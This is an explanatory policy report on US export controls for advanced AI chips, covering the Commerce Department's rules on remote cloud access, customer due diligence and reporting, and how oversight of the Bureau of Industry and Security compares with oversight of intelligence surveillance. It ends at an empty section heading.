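# Independent oversight of US chip export controls and cloud customer reporting

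## What do the chip export and cloud customer rules let the Commerce Department decide and collect?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes, administers and enforces export controls on civilian goods and on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. These controls cover the advanced chips that train and run artificial intelligence. A company needs an export license from BIS to send the chips to certain countries or buyers, or for certain uses. The company tells the government in its application who will receive the chips and, increasingly, who will use them over a network. Since November 19, 2026, the controls have also applied to data centers outside the United States that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. BIS had long left such data centers alone.

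BIS can demand this information without asking a judge first, and Congress has exempted most of its decisions from ordinary court review. Whether it needs an independent overseer depends a good deal on how much it can decide and how much it learns about people who never deal with it directly.

### The law behind the controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gets most of its power from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). According to the legal summary in the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the act lets BIS regulate exports, reexports and in-country transfers. An export leaves the United States, a reexport goes from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer is a change of user or use within a single foreign country, even if the chip doesn't move. BIS may also list controlled items, require licenses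 for them, and do whatever else is necessary to carry out the act, provided no other law forbids it. ECRA also lets BIS inspect a company's books and issue subpoenas in its investigations.

The act also exempts BIS from the usual requirement, under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), to publish a proposed rule and take public comments before adopting a final version. BIS's January 2026 rule on chip sales to China took effect on the day it was published, with no comment period. The November 2026 rule is an "interim final rule", which binds companies at once while the agency collects comments. Those comments are due by January 19, 2027, two months after the duties began.

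The rules are in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), parts 730 to 774 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. They determine whether a company needs a license and what policy BIS will apply when reviewing the application. Under a "presumption of denial", the applicant should expect a refusal. Under "case-by-case review", BIS and the other departments that review applications weigh each one with no stated presumption for or against approval. Changing the policy from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review can open a market worth billions of dollars, even if the wording of the license requirement stays the same.

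The EAR's definition of "knowledge" effectively requires sellers to verify their customers (know-your-customer, or KYC), even where no rule spells out what to ask. Many EAR duties apply only when a seller knows of a forbidden user or use. But the regulations define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability, and they let BIS infer that awareness from a seller's willful avoidance of the facts. A chip seller that declines to ask who is behind a shell company in Singapore is therefore in no better position than one that asked and learned the buyer was forbidden.

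### The gap that cloud computing left

The controls on buying chips have covered Chinese companies abroad since November 17, 2023, when the US began requiring a license for advanced chips bound for any company headquartered in Macau or in "Country Group D:5". That group is the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), a legal commentary, explains that the requirement covers those companies' subsidiaries wherever they operate. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed this in guidance on May 31, 2026, because an abandoned rule (discussed below) had left the point in doubt. The guidance added that bona fide data center operators did not have to stop using chips they already had, "until further notice".

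BIS did not treat providing computing power over a network as an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, traces this position to a January 2009 advisory opinion, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. A Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary therefore needed a license to buy a rack of advanced chips, but not to rent the same rack from a local data center.

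### The rule of November 19, 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed much of this gap with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, following an executive order that replaced the term. According to BIS's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the National Security Council (the president's foreign policy staff) and the Treasury ordered and drafted the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026), had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". An overseer with access only to BIS's files might therefore not learn who made the most important decision of the year.

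The central control requires a license for the chips, not for the rental contract. A company needs a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips when it knows that they will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in a D:5 country or Macau. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP), the export rules' measure of chip computing power. BIS reviews the applications case by case.

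Lawfully exported chips can come under the control later. If a data center bought its chips for local customers and then starts serving a Chinese company above the threshold, BIS treats the change as a new transfer, and the owner or operator needs a license. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm client alert, notes that this applies even to an operator that had no part in the original sale. The control also covers chips built into foreign products, because the EAR's usual exemption for foreign goods with only a small share of American content does not apply.

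Operators that served such customers before the rule came out have 90 days from its effective date, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions", which is a little odd, since one would expect a fine. Perhaps this is because continuing an old service involves no new transfer for BIS to punish, whereas BIS can always refuse the operator's next shipment of chips. Morrison Foerster describe the rule's assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments as "significant but contestable", which seems fair, since BIS took the opposite position in its own opinions of 2009 and 2014.

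Data centers, foreign chip factories and chip exporters must also perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in D:5 countries or Macau. This inquiry is broader than the license requirement, which depends on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. A provider may therefore have to look into a 5 percent Chinese shareholder in a Brazilian start-up, even though that holding would never trigger the license requirement.

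BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show their users. It reasons that these do not pose the same threat. But to rely on the exemption safely, a provider has to know what its customer runs on the rented chips as well as who the customer is.

The rule also adds a license requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the buyer is, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or a lower standing in the export control system.

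Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States can receive chips in the five countries without this license, provided that someone reports on the shipments. Stan says the reports are monthly and implies that the exempt American companies file them, while Morrison Foerster says the duty falls on the exporter, reexporter or transferor. Morrison Foerster is probably right, since EAR duties usually rest on whoever ships the goods. BIS's summary of the rule mentions only "certain reporting requirements", without saying what the reports must contain. The contents matter more for oversight than the frequency, because the government could learn about American sellers from a monthly count of chips but would need a monthly list of users to learn about everyone who rents from them.

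### From one chip to the threshold

A figure of 12,000,000 means little without the formula behind it, which comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. In each step, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Engineers conventionally count this as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2, and "2 × MacTOPS" is generally the speed a manufacturer advertises. Bit length is the size of the numbers involved. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest product counts. The speeds must be for dense matrices, without the gain some chips get by skipping zeros.

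For example, Nvidia lists the H200, a common data-center chip, at a dense speed of about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. The TPP is the same with 16-bit numbers because the bit length doubles while the speed halves. A cluster's TPP is the sum of its chips' TPPs. License applicants already had to report that sum under the version of the EAR that CustomsMobile, an online mirror of the regulations, carried in August 2026.

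A data center can provide a Chinese company with up to 757 H200s without crossing the threshold, since 12,000,000 divided by 15,832 is 757.96. At eight chips per server, crossing it takes 95 servers. It takes only 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s, which have a TPP of roughly 36,000 each.

Suppose a Malaysian company wants to install 1,000 H200s near Singapore and rent 800 of them to an AI developer in Shenzhen. The 800 chips come to 12,665,600 TPP. The seller needs a license because Malaysia is one of the five added countries. The data-center control also applies because the seller knows about the Shenzhen customer. If the Malaysian company finds that customer only a year after delivery, it must go to BIS itself. If an American corporation owns the data center, reports replace the five-country license requirement, but the data-center control still applies because it covers chips in foreign data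 centers regardless of who owns them.

If the developer instead rented only 700 chips, the total would be 11,082,400 TPP, which is below the threshold. But the rule also counts "linked data centers", which share resources over a network and work as one, so another 100 chips at a linked site in Indonesia would bring the total back to 800. The rule is less clear about two unrelated Chinese customers who rent 400 chips each. BIS's preamble refers to computing power for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster describes a threshold for "companies" and advises clients to comment on how the aggregation works. On the plural reading, a provider would have to track the combined computing power rented by all its Chinese customers to know whether it was breaking the law.

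TPP measures processing speed, not how long the chips are used, so it does not distinguish a customer that rents 758 chips for an afternoon from one that keeps them for a year. In all these cases the developer in Shenzhen is not the applicant, so the government learns its name, its owners and perhaps the nature of its work from someone else's paperwork.

### What sellers of H200-class chips must hand over

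The January 2026 rule is more explicit about what BIS collects. It took effect on January 15 and replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports from the United States to China and Macau of chips with a TPP under 21,000 and a memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X both qualify. President Trump had announced a month earlier that the government would take a share of the proceeds. To get case-by-case review, an exporter has to submit a long certification, and BIS reserves the right to confirm its accuracy by "any methods it deems appropriate".

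In its certification, the exporter states how many units it has sold in the United States, affirms that sales to China will not delay American orders, and shows that the computing power it ships to China and Macau is no more than 50 percent of what it has shipped to American customers for the same product. An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from every shipment. BIS may revoke a laboratory's qualification "at any time and for any reason", and the exporter then loses the milder review until it finds another laboratory.

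The rest concerns the buyer and the buyer's customers. The exporter has to give BIS:

- a list of intended remote users of the chips who are in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in one of those places;
- a description of the KYC procedures by which the receiving data center keeps out military users and other forbidden parties;
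- a description of the data center's physical security;
- verification, where the recipient rents out computing power, that it will not pass models trained on the chips to anyone whom the license did not disclose, unless BIS agrees.

The first item is the most direct case of customer reporting in the current rules. A Chinese provider of infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the renting of computing power over a network, that wants H200s must in effect give its American supplier a customer list to pass on to the US government. The last item extends beyond the chips to the AI models customers train on them, giving BIS a say in who may receive those models as a condition of the chip sale.

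BIS expected the rule to add 100 license applications and 28.3 hours of paperwork a year, or about 17 minutes per application. That seems too little time to compile a customer list, supply data and a security description, so the estimate deserves little weight as a measure of what the rule collects.

Together, the November and January rules also show how much depends on BIS's choice of policy. If a Chinese company wants to use 1,000 H200s and imports them from the United States to Shanghai, BIS reviews the application case by case. If the company's own subsidiary in Singapore buys them, the January rule keeps the presumption of denial. If a Singaporean data center buys them and rents them to the company, the November rule calls for case-by-case review. BIS did not have to defend this pattern in a comment period before either rule took effect, though there may be good reasons for it.

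### Chip designers and approved data centers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) receives details about chip designers through their suppliers, as it does about cloud customers. In January 2025, its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set up a similar arrangement for foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, and for the firms that package the chips. Foundries vet new design customers and report to BIS on the riskier ones. A foundry must also presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-center chip unless it can show otherwise, and the simplest way to do so is for the designer to have "approved" or "authorized" status. The November 2026 rule limited the other ways of overcoming the presumption for designers in countries that now face a license requirement, so more of them depend on a status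 that BIS controls.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has also tried approving customers in advance. Its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) allowed it to vet a foreign data center once, and the data center could then receive chips without a new license for each shipment.

### The rule that BIS never enforced

The most ambitious of these schemes never went into operation. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, in the last days of the Biden administration. It would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide, with terms that varied by country tier, and it added a control on the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of certain closed AI models. Companies were to comply from May 15, 2025. According to *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for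 AI Chips*, BIS announced two days earlier that it would rescind the rule and tell its enforcement staff to ignore it in the meantime.

BIS left the rule unenforced for eighteen months before formally rescinding it in November 2026. Until then it remained in the regulations, and companies had to work out which parts still mattered. Morrison Foerster point out that some of its provisions had restated older guidance, so nobody could be sure whether that guidance had been withdrawn too. BIS tried to clear this up on May 31, 2026. Many agencies decline to enforce rules they dislike, but this episode shows that the published regulations are an incomplete record of what BIS has decided. Anyone who wants to review its decisions will also need its announcements and internal instructions.

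### Cloud duties that Commerce only proposed

Three other measures are not law, though discussions of cloud oversight often treat them as if they were. They would have gone considerably further than the duties above, particularly inside the United States. The November rule applies only to exports, reexports and transfers abroad, so it does not cover a data center in Virginia that rents American chips to a Chinese customer.

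In January 2024 Commerce proposed requiring US providers of cloud infrastructure (IaaS), and their foreign resellers, to identify every foreign customer. Providers would have collected names, addresses, means of payment, contact details and internet addresses, and would have told Commerce when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could assist malicious hacking. Commerce based the proposal on the president's emergency economic powers, not on the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA).

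In September 2024 BIS proposed requiring quarterly reports from American companies that trained, or planned to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, or that acquired a cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. Reaching the cluster threshold would take about 101,000 H200 chips at 16-bit speed, about 133 times the November rule's threshold. The proposal would have covered a few very large developers, while the November rule can cover a mid-sized rental contract.

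The Biden administration left office in January 2025 without finalizing either proposal. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the September proposal on the first day of his second term. The January 2024 proposal also rested on an order from Trump's first term, which that revocation did not affect. An agency can finalize a proposal long after publishing it, so a provider should check the Federal Register before assuming that either has been abandoned.

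The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would amend ECRA to let BIS control remote access to a chip directly, wherever the chip is. The House passed one version in September 2024, which lapsed at the end of that Congress, and another in January 2026, which then needed the Senate's approval. The November rule regulates access only by controlling the chips' movement or change of use, as one would expect from an agency still working without such a law.

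### What BIS can know and what it can do

Leaving the proposals aside, BIS can hold the following about a customer, mostly without any contact with that customer:

- its name and its role in a licensed shipment, as buyer, recipient or end user;
- the location of its headquarters and ultimate parent, and any ownership or control by persons in D:5 countries or Macau that a supplier's due diligence turns up;
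- its identity as a remote user, if it plans to rent H200-class chips in China or Macau and has ties to one of the eight listed places;
- the number, type and aggregate TPP of the chips in a license application;
- the KYC procedures and physical security of the data center that it uses, for H200-class sales;
- shipments to US-owned companies in the five added countries, through the periodic reports;
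- a foundry's findings about it, if it designs chips and the foundry considers it a risk;
- anything relevant in its suppliers' records, which the EAR oblige them to keep for five years and which BIS can inspect or subpoena.

With that information, BIS or the Commerce Department can:

- grant or refuse a license, or attach conditions to it, including conditions on who may receive a trained model;
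- decide whether a foreign data center may go on serving a Chinese customer above the threshold, and withhold future chips if it does so without a license;
- move a class of chips or a destination between presumption of denial and case-by-case review;
- add a country to the five that now need licenses;
- impose a license requirement on a single company by letter, as the government did to Nvidia over its H20 chip in April 2025;
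- put a foreign company on the Entity List, a public register of parties to whom exports need a license, or temporarily bar exports to it;
- disqualify a testing laboratory;
- announce that it will not enforce a rule that is still on the books.

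## Who checks the Bureau now, and what does intelligence surveillance have that it lacks?

Other departments review BIS's license decisions before they take effect, the head of BIS hears appeals, and two committees of Congress can ask to read the files. Only the committees are independent of the President, and they cannot stop a decision unless Congress passes a law. The executive branch and Congress also review intelligence surveillance, but judges approve much of it in advance, and Congress has created a standing board to examine some of it afterwards.

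### How an application moves through the government

In the earlier example of the Malaysian company that wants H200 chips to rent to a developer in Shenzhen, the American supplier applies to BIS for a license. Fergusson, Kerr and Casey (2021) explain in *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* that the Departments of State, Defense and Energy may review any application, though they can waive that right for certain goods or destinations. If BIS wants to approve the sale and Defense wants to refuse it, the dispute can go up through three committees to the President.

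| Latest day | Step |
|---|---|
| 9 | BIS refers the application to the other departments, unless it grants, refuses or returns it at once |
| 39 | Each department recommends approval or refusal. It must give a legal basis for a refusal, and its silence counts as no objection |
| 53 | The chair of the Operating Committee, where the departments' representatives meet, decides |
| 58 | A department that disagrees appeals to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, which consists of assistant secretaries |
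| 69 | The Advisory Committee votes |
| 74 | The head of a dissenting department appeals to the Export Administration Review Board, where the secretaries of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy vote |
| 85 | The Review Board decides by majority |
| 90 | A dissenting secretary appeals to the President, who has no deadline |

The days in the table come from adding up the time limits for each step. The limits total exactly 90 days, which is what the rules allow for the whole process, although some steps, such as a request for more information, can pause the count.

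Commerce has the most power at the lowest level, the Operating Committee. The Secretary of Commerce picks the committee's chair, who hears the other departments' recommendations but does not have to follow the majority. The U.S. Code permits majority votes there on jet engine technology, commercial communications satellites, and "emerging or foundational technology". Chips are not on that list, so the chair probably decides most chip cases alone. Commerce can lose at a higher level, on the Review Board, where three secretaries who agree can outvote the fourth.

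This review is a real check, and may be a strong one for a sale that worries the Pentagon, but it is not independent. Everyone with a vote works for the President, and the procedure comes from a 1995 executive order, which a President can amend without asking Congress. The reviewers also decide only whether the chips should go. No step requires anyone to ask whether BIS needed the Shenzhen developer's name, how long BIS should keep the name or who else may see it. In principle the Energy Department could oppose a refusal as hard as Defense opposes an approval, but none of the three departments is responsible for representing exporters, let alone their customers.

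### Who holds the pen

The process in the table covers license applications, but not new rules, demands for company records or additions to the Entity List. A separate committee of the same departments (and sometimes the Treasury) adds companies to the list by majority vote, with Commerce as chair.

A recent dispute suggests that a majority may not be enough to list a company. Megaspeed is at the center of a controversy about possible chip smuggling to China (Lotz and Pantazi, 2026, *Senate panel authorizes Lutnick subpoena if he skips hearing*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a television interview that the Treasury and other departments had agreed to put Megaspeed on a list of companies that raise national security concerns, but that Commerce "has the pen". According to the same report, some in the administration had come to believe that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was delaying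 action. If Bessent meant the Entity List, Commerce can hold up a decision that the other departments have already made, by not publishing it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November 2026 rule on overseas data centers. Interagency review is designed for cases where Commerce decides and other departments object, but here two other bodies decided and Commerce issued the result. The Treasury is not one of the three departments that review licenses, and it attends the Review Board only by invitation. The National Security Council works for the President, who hears the final appeal in any license dispute. A Secretary of Defense who thought BIS was applying the new rule badly could therefore end up appealing to the office whose staff helped write it.

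This shows that Commerce cannot do whatever it likes with the chip rules, but a contest between departments is a poor substitute for review. Commerce apparently prevailed in the Megaspeed case, at least for a time, while the other departments got their way in the November case. The outcome seems to depend on which department has more influence with the President, and nobody outside the administration had a formal say in either decision.

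Some outsiders may have had an informal chance to review and influence draft rules. Lotz and Pantazi report that Senator Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, described testimony by Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, at a hearing on December 3. By Kim's account, Teter said that he had direct access to shape Commerce's export control rules before they came out, and that he had shared draft directives with Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance. If that is right, the companies with the most at stake have seen drafts that BIS's exemption from public comment periods keeps from everyone else.

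### An appeal to the head of the same agency

If BIS refuses the license for the Malaysian sale, it must give the supplier the legal basis for the refusal and describe changes that would allow BIS to reconsider. The supplier may then appeal under Part 756 of the EAR, which BIS's *Appeals and Judicial Review* sets out as it stood in July 2025.

The appeal goes to the Under Secretary of Commerce for Industry and Security, who runs BIS and may hand the case to a deputy or another BIS official. The supplier has 45 days from the date on the refusal to explain in writing why BIS should reverse it. It might argue that the customer can easily get comparable chips from a non-American source. The Under Secretary may grant or deny an informal hearing, where courtroom rules of evidence do not apply and a supplier that wants a transcript normally pays for it.

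The Under Secretary must decide within "a reasonable time" and give reasons in writing. The decision may rest on any information BIS has, and Part 756 does not require disclosing it to the supplier. The refusal stays in force during the appeal unless the Under Secretary suspends it. The decision is final, apart from the narrow court challenges that ECRA leaves open. If a case reaches court, the government may show the judge classified evidence that the other side never sees.

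The process is also odd when a dispute has already gone up through the committees. If four cabinet secretaries settled it on the Review Board, the supplier must ask the Under Secretary, who ranks below all of them, to reconsider. An Under Secretary would probably be reluctant to reopen their decision.

Anyone "directly and adversely affected" by what BIS has done can appeal, not just applicants, so the developer in Shenzhen may well qualify if it has lost its computing power. But BIS sends the refusal to the applicant, the 45-day appeal period runs from the date on that notice, and the license file is confidential. The developer will not know that there is anything to appeal unless the supplier tells it.

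Several of the most important decisions are outside the procedure altogether. Nobody can use it to appeal:

- the issue, amendment or repeal of a regulation, which covers the November rule and any switch between presumption of denial and case-by-case review;
- a refusal to take a company off the Entity List, or off two similar lists of unverified parties and military end users;
- most penalties and orders that bar a company from exporting, which have their own procedure elsewhere in the EAR;
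- a decision on whether one particular license exception is available for certain military items.

A company can ask BIS to change a regulation at any time, but BIS has no duty under Part 756 to answer. The problem is worst for companies on the Entity List. BIS adds a company to the list by amending a regulation, so the company cannot appeal the addition. It also cannot appeal a later refusal to remove it.

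License applicants can still appeal refusals, and it seems a company can also appeal a letter that imposes a license requirement on it alone. A testing laboratory can probably appeal its disqualification too, but the January 2026 rule lets BIS disqualify a laboratory for any reason, so it is hard to see what the laboratory would argue.

### What Congress can see

Outsiders cannot follow individual cases in BIS's files because ECRA makes the files confidential. Under 50 U.S.C. § 4820(h), BIS must withhold from the public whatever it obtains through license applications, reporting duties, investigations and its other operations under the act, even if someone requests it under the Freedom of Information Act. The Secretary of Commerce may release information after deciding that release is in the national interest.

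This rule benefits customers as well as BIS, because a rival cannot look up how many chips the Shenzhen developer rents. It also prevents the developer from looking up its own information and researchers from testing whether BIS treats similar applicants alike. The same section lets BIS share license files, case by case, with departments that have no part in enforcing export controls.

Congress has much better access to BIS's information. BIS must give a committee with jurisdiction any information it obtained under the act if the chair or the ranking member, the senior member from the minority party, asks for it. The ranking member's right to ask matters because the chair will often belong to the President's party and may prefer not to. The committee must keep confidential submissions secret unless the full committee finds that secrecy is contrary to the national interest. The act also states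 that its confidentiality rule does not justify withholding information from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress.

Congress also receives some information without requesting it. The President must notify the Senate Banking Committee and the House Foreign Affairs Committee in advance of every proposed amendment to the EAR and explain it, so the committees learn of a rule before the public does. But the law sets no minimum notice period and gives the committees no power to delay the rule.

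Commerce must also report to Congress by December 31 each year on how it carried out the act in the previous fiscal year. The U.S. Code requires the report to include license processing times, changes to the rules, enforcement actions and a summary of licenses that BIS approved for "proscribed persons", among other things. It does not require the report to say how many customers' records BIS holds, how many appeals it received or how they ended. Fiscal year 2026 ended on September 30, seven weeks before the November rule took effect, so the first annual report that has to cover the rule is due at the end of 2027.

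The *Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act* became law on August 19, 2025. It requires Commerce to send the same two committees a more detailed yearly report that lists individual license applications. Each entry includes the applicant, the item, the end user and its location, the estimated value, the date and the decision. The report also gives the date, place and result of any check on how a buyer is using the goods. Only the aggregate statistics are public. The first report was due by August 19, 2026, subject to funding.

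The law is narrower than its title suggests. It covers only sales to companies located in a D:5 country, such as China, that are also on the Entity List or the military end user list. The report would leave out the Malaysian sale and any sale to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore, because neither buyer is in a D:5 country. It would also leave out a direct sale to the developer in Shenzhen unless the developer was already on one of the two lists. The chip rules now deal with these kinds of transaction, and a committee that wants to know about them has to think to ask.

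Congressional committees do ask questions when there is a scandal. On December 3, 2026, the Senate Banking Committee authorized its chair, Tim Scott, to subpoena Lutnick if he fails to appear at a public hearing on December 17. Lotz and Pantazi report that securing his promise to testify took repeated negotiations, subpoena threats and White House involvement. No one audibly opposed the vote, although Lutnick serves a President of the committee majority's own party. Congress can therefore force the Commerce Department to explain itself in public. But it took a national controversy about Nvidia to get that far, and a single refused license or excessive demand for customer records is unlikely to cause one.

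### Bills that would let Congress block a sale

Several members of Congress want a say before BIS approves a sale. As of December 4, 2026, their main bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, was close to passing as part of the annual defense bill.

The House text, the U.S. Congress' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025), would require BIS to send the two committees a copy of the application at least 30 days before approving a license for advanced chips to a company in China or another "country of concern". BIS would also have to name the end user, list the license conditions and certify, among other things, that the sale would not help the country's military or leave American buyers short of chips. If Congress enacted a joint resolution against the sale within the 30 days, BIS could not issue the license. The bill covers chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and the H200 is well above that threshold.

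The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version on January 21, 2026, by 42 votes to 2. That version lengthened the wait to 60 days during the summer recess and required BIS to refuse all sales of chips more powerful than the H200 to those countries (Khawam, 2026, *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*). Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a Senate companion with a similar 30-day notice on April 30, according to the advocacy group FDD Action (2026).

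In July Banks got a version of the AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's defense bill. The summary in WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) includes certifications to Congress and a ban on blanket approvals, but no power for Congress to block a license. By mid-October the full House had passed its own defense bill, while the Senate's had cleared the Armed Services Committee (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). On December 3 Scott backed the chip measures (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). According to Faisal, in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), Scott's was the last approval the negotiators needed, and the agreed package gives Congress a 30-day window to block licenses. That window is likely but not certain, because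 Faisal draws partly on other outlets' reporting and the negotiators had not yet released the text. Both houses still have to pass the final bill, and the President has to sign it.

The window may not be worth much. Congress borrowed the idea from arms sales, where it has had a similar power since the 1970s. Khawam counts about 300 resolutions of disapproval, none of which has blocked a sale. A President who wants the sale will veto the resolution, and Congress then needs two thirds of both houses to override it.

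Khawam argues that Congress's real influence over arms sales comes before formal notice, in an informal stage that the law does not require. The State Department shows the committees a planned sale about 20 to 40 days before it gives that notice. If a chair or ranking member objects, the department generally waits and negotiates. The House text has no such stage for chips, so BIS and the committees would have to develop the custom themselves, and a President who disliked it could end it.

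Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, introduced a bill in August 2025 that would require congressional approval for most shipments of advanced AI chips to China. It has not become law. According to Congress.wiki, a site that summarizes legislation, Commerce would have to approve each shipment after a security review, and a majority of both houses would then have to pass a joint resolution allowing it, with narrow exceptions. Under the AI OVERWATCH Act, by contrast, a sale that the President favors goes ahead unless two thirds of both houses oppose it. Krishnamoorthi's bill would amount to a ban on most sales, because Congress seldom passes anything within a commercial deadline.

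Both bills guard against BIS approving too many exports. Neither would help a company whose application BIS wrongly refused, or a customer whose details BIS had no good reason to collect. The AI OVERWATCH Act would spread customers' details more widely, because the committees would receive whole applications. Faisal reports that the same defense package includes the Chip Security Act, which would have Commerce require location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported AI chips. BIS may therefore soon know more about customers.

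### How surveillance oversight works

Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 1978, after a Senate inquiry found that intelligence agencies had spied on Americans for decades with little legal control. The act created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC). The Chief Justice chooses its eleven judges from sitting federal district judges, and each serves a single term of up to seven years.

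Suppose the FBI wants to tap the phone of someone in Virginia whom it suspects of working for a foreign government. Its agents set out the evidence, and the Attorney General or a senior deputy approves the application. A FISC judge decides whether there is probable cause to believe that the person is an agent of a foreign power and uses that phone. The judge also checks the "minimization procedures", which limit what the government may keep and share about Americans. The judge can refuse the application or demand changes, and the government can appeal a refusal to a special court of review.

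Under Section 702, which Congress added to the act in 2008, the government can collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without a court order for each target. The court instead reviews the program's general rules, normally once a year. These rules govern how analysts choose targets, what they may keep and how they may search it.

The court ordinarily hears only from the government. Since 2015 it has had a panel of outside advisers with security clearances, known as *amici curiae* (friends of the court). The court must appoint one of them when an application raises a new or significant question of law, unless it finds the appointment inappropriate. The adviser may argue for privacy and civil liberties or explain a technology, but does not represent the target, who does not know about the case.

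The court continues to supervise surveillance after approving it. Its rules of procedure require the government to report its own breaches of an order and correct any false statement it has made. This may be the system's most useful feature for anyone considering how to oversee BIS, because it requires an agency to tell an independent body about its mistakes while the program is still running.

Other institutions review surveillance after it happens. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) can examine whole counterterrorism programs, and inspectors general audit the agencies from inside. The law requires the President to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed". The Justice Department sends the committees the court's significant opinions, and since 2015 the government has had to review such opinions for declassification and publish what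 it can.

Congress also gave Section 702 an expiry date in 2008 and set new ones when it renewed the program in 2012, 2018 and 2024, so the agencies had to come back and defend it. ECRA, by contrast, is permanent. Earlier export control laws did expire, but this was a weak check because presidents used emergency economic powers to keep the controls going for most of the 24 years before ECRA, as Fergusson and colleagues recount.

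Redress, the ability of an affected person to complain and get a remedy, is the weakest part of the system. If prosecutors use surveillance evidence in a criminal trial, they must notify the defendant, who can ask the judge to exclude it. Most targets never face trial and never find out they were watched. In 2022 an executive order created a Data Protection Review Court inside the Justice Department for people in approved foreign countries, which are mainly in Europe and do not include China. The court gives each complainant a special advocate, but its answer neither confirms nor denies that any surveillance took place.

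### The comparison, function by function

| Function | Intelligence surveillance | Nearest equivalent for BIS | In export controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval elsewhere in the executive branch | The Attorney General approves applications to the FISC | State, Defense and Energy review license applications, but not demands for records | Partial |
| Independent approval in advance | A FISC judge approves individual orders, or a program's rules | None | Absent |
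| An outside voice in secret proceedings | Cleared advisers to the FISC | None, though an applicant can argue its own case | Absent |
| Duty to report breaches to an independent body | The government reports its own breaches to the FISC | None | Absent |
| Standing review of whole programs | PCLOB | None | Absent |
| Internal audit and investigation | Inspectors general of the Justice Department and the intelligence agencies | The Commerce Department's inspector general | Present |
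| Oversight by Congress | The intelligence and judiciary committees | Senate Banking and House Foreign Affairs, with a right to see files, and GAO | Present |
| Redress | Motions to exclude evidence; the Data Protection Review Court | Part 756 appeals inside BIS; narrow court challenges | Partial |
| Publication of decisions | Declassified court opinions | Published rules and aggregate license statistics | Partial |
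| Expiry date | Section 702 | None | Absent |

Some of these marks are debatable, but "Present" seems fair for congressional oversight of BIS. A single ranking member has the right to demand license files, which is a strong power. In intelligence, by contrast, the President may tell only eight leaders of Congress about the most sensitive covert operations. The two committees that oversee BIS do have many other duties (Senate Banking also handles banks, housing and securities), whereas the intelligence committees have one subject. Members have also mostly used their oversight of BIS to ask whether it is too lenient.

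The "partial" rating for redress favors surveillance more than it may seem to. A refused exporter knows that BIS has refused it and gets written reasons, which is more than most surveillance targets ever get. But no one outside BIS hears the exporter's ordinary appeal. The exporter's customers are in much the same position as surveillance targets, since they may not know that the government has a file on them.

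### Where the surveillance model has failed

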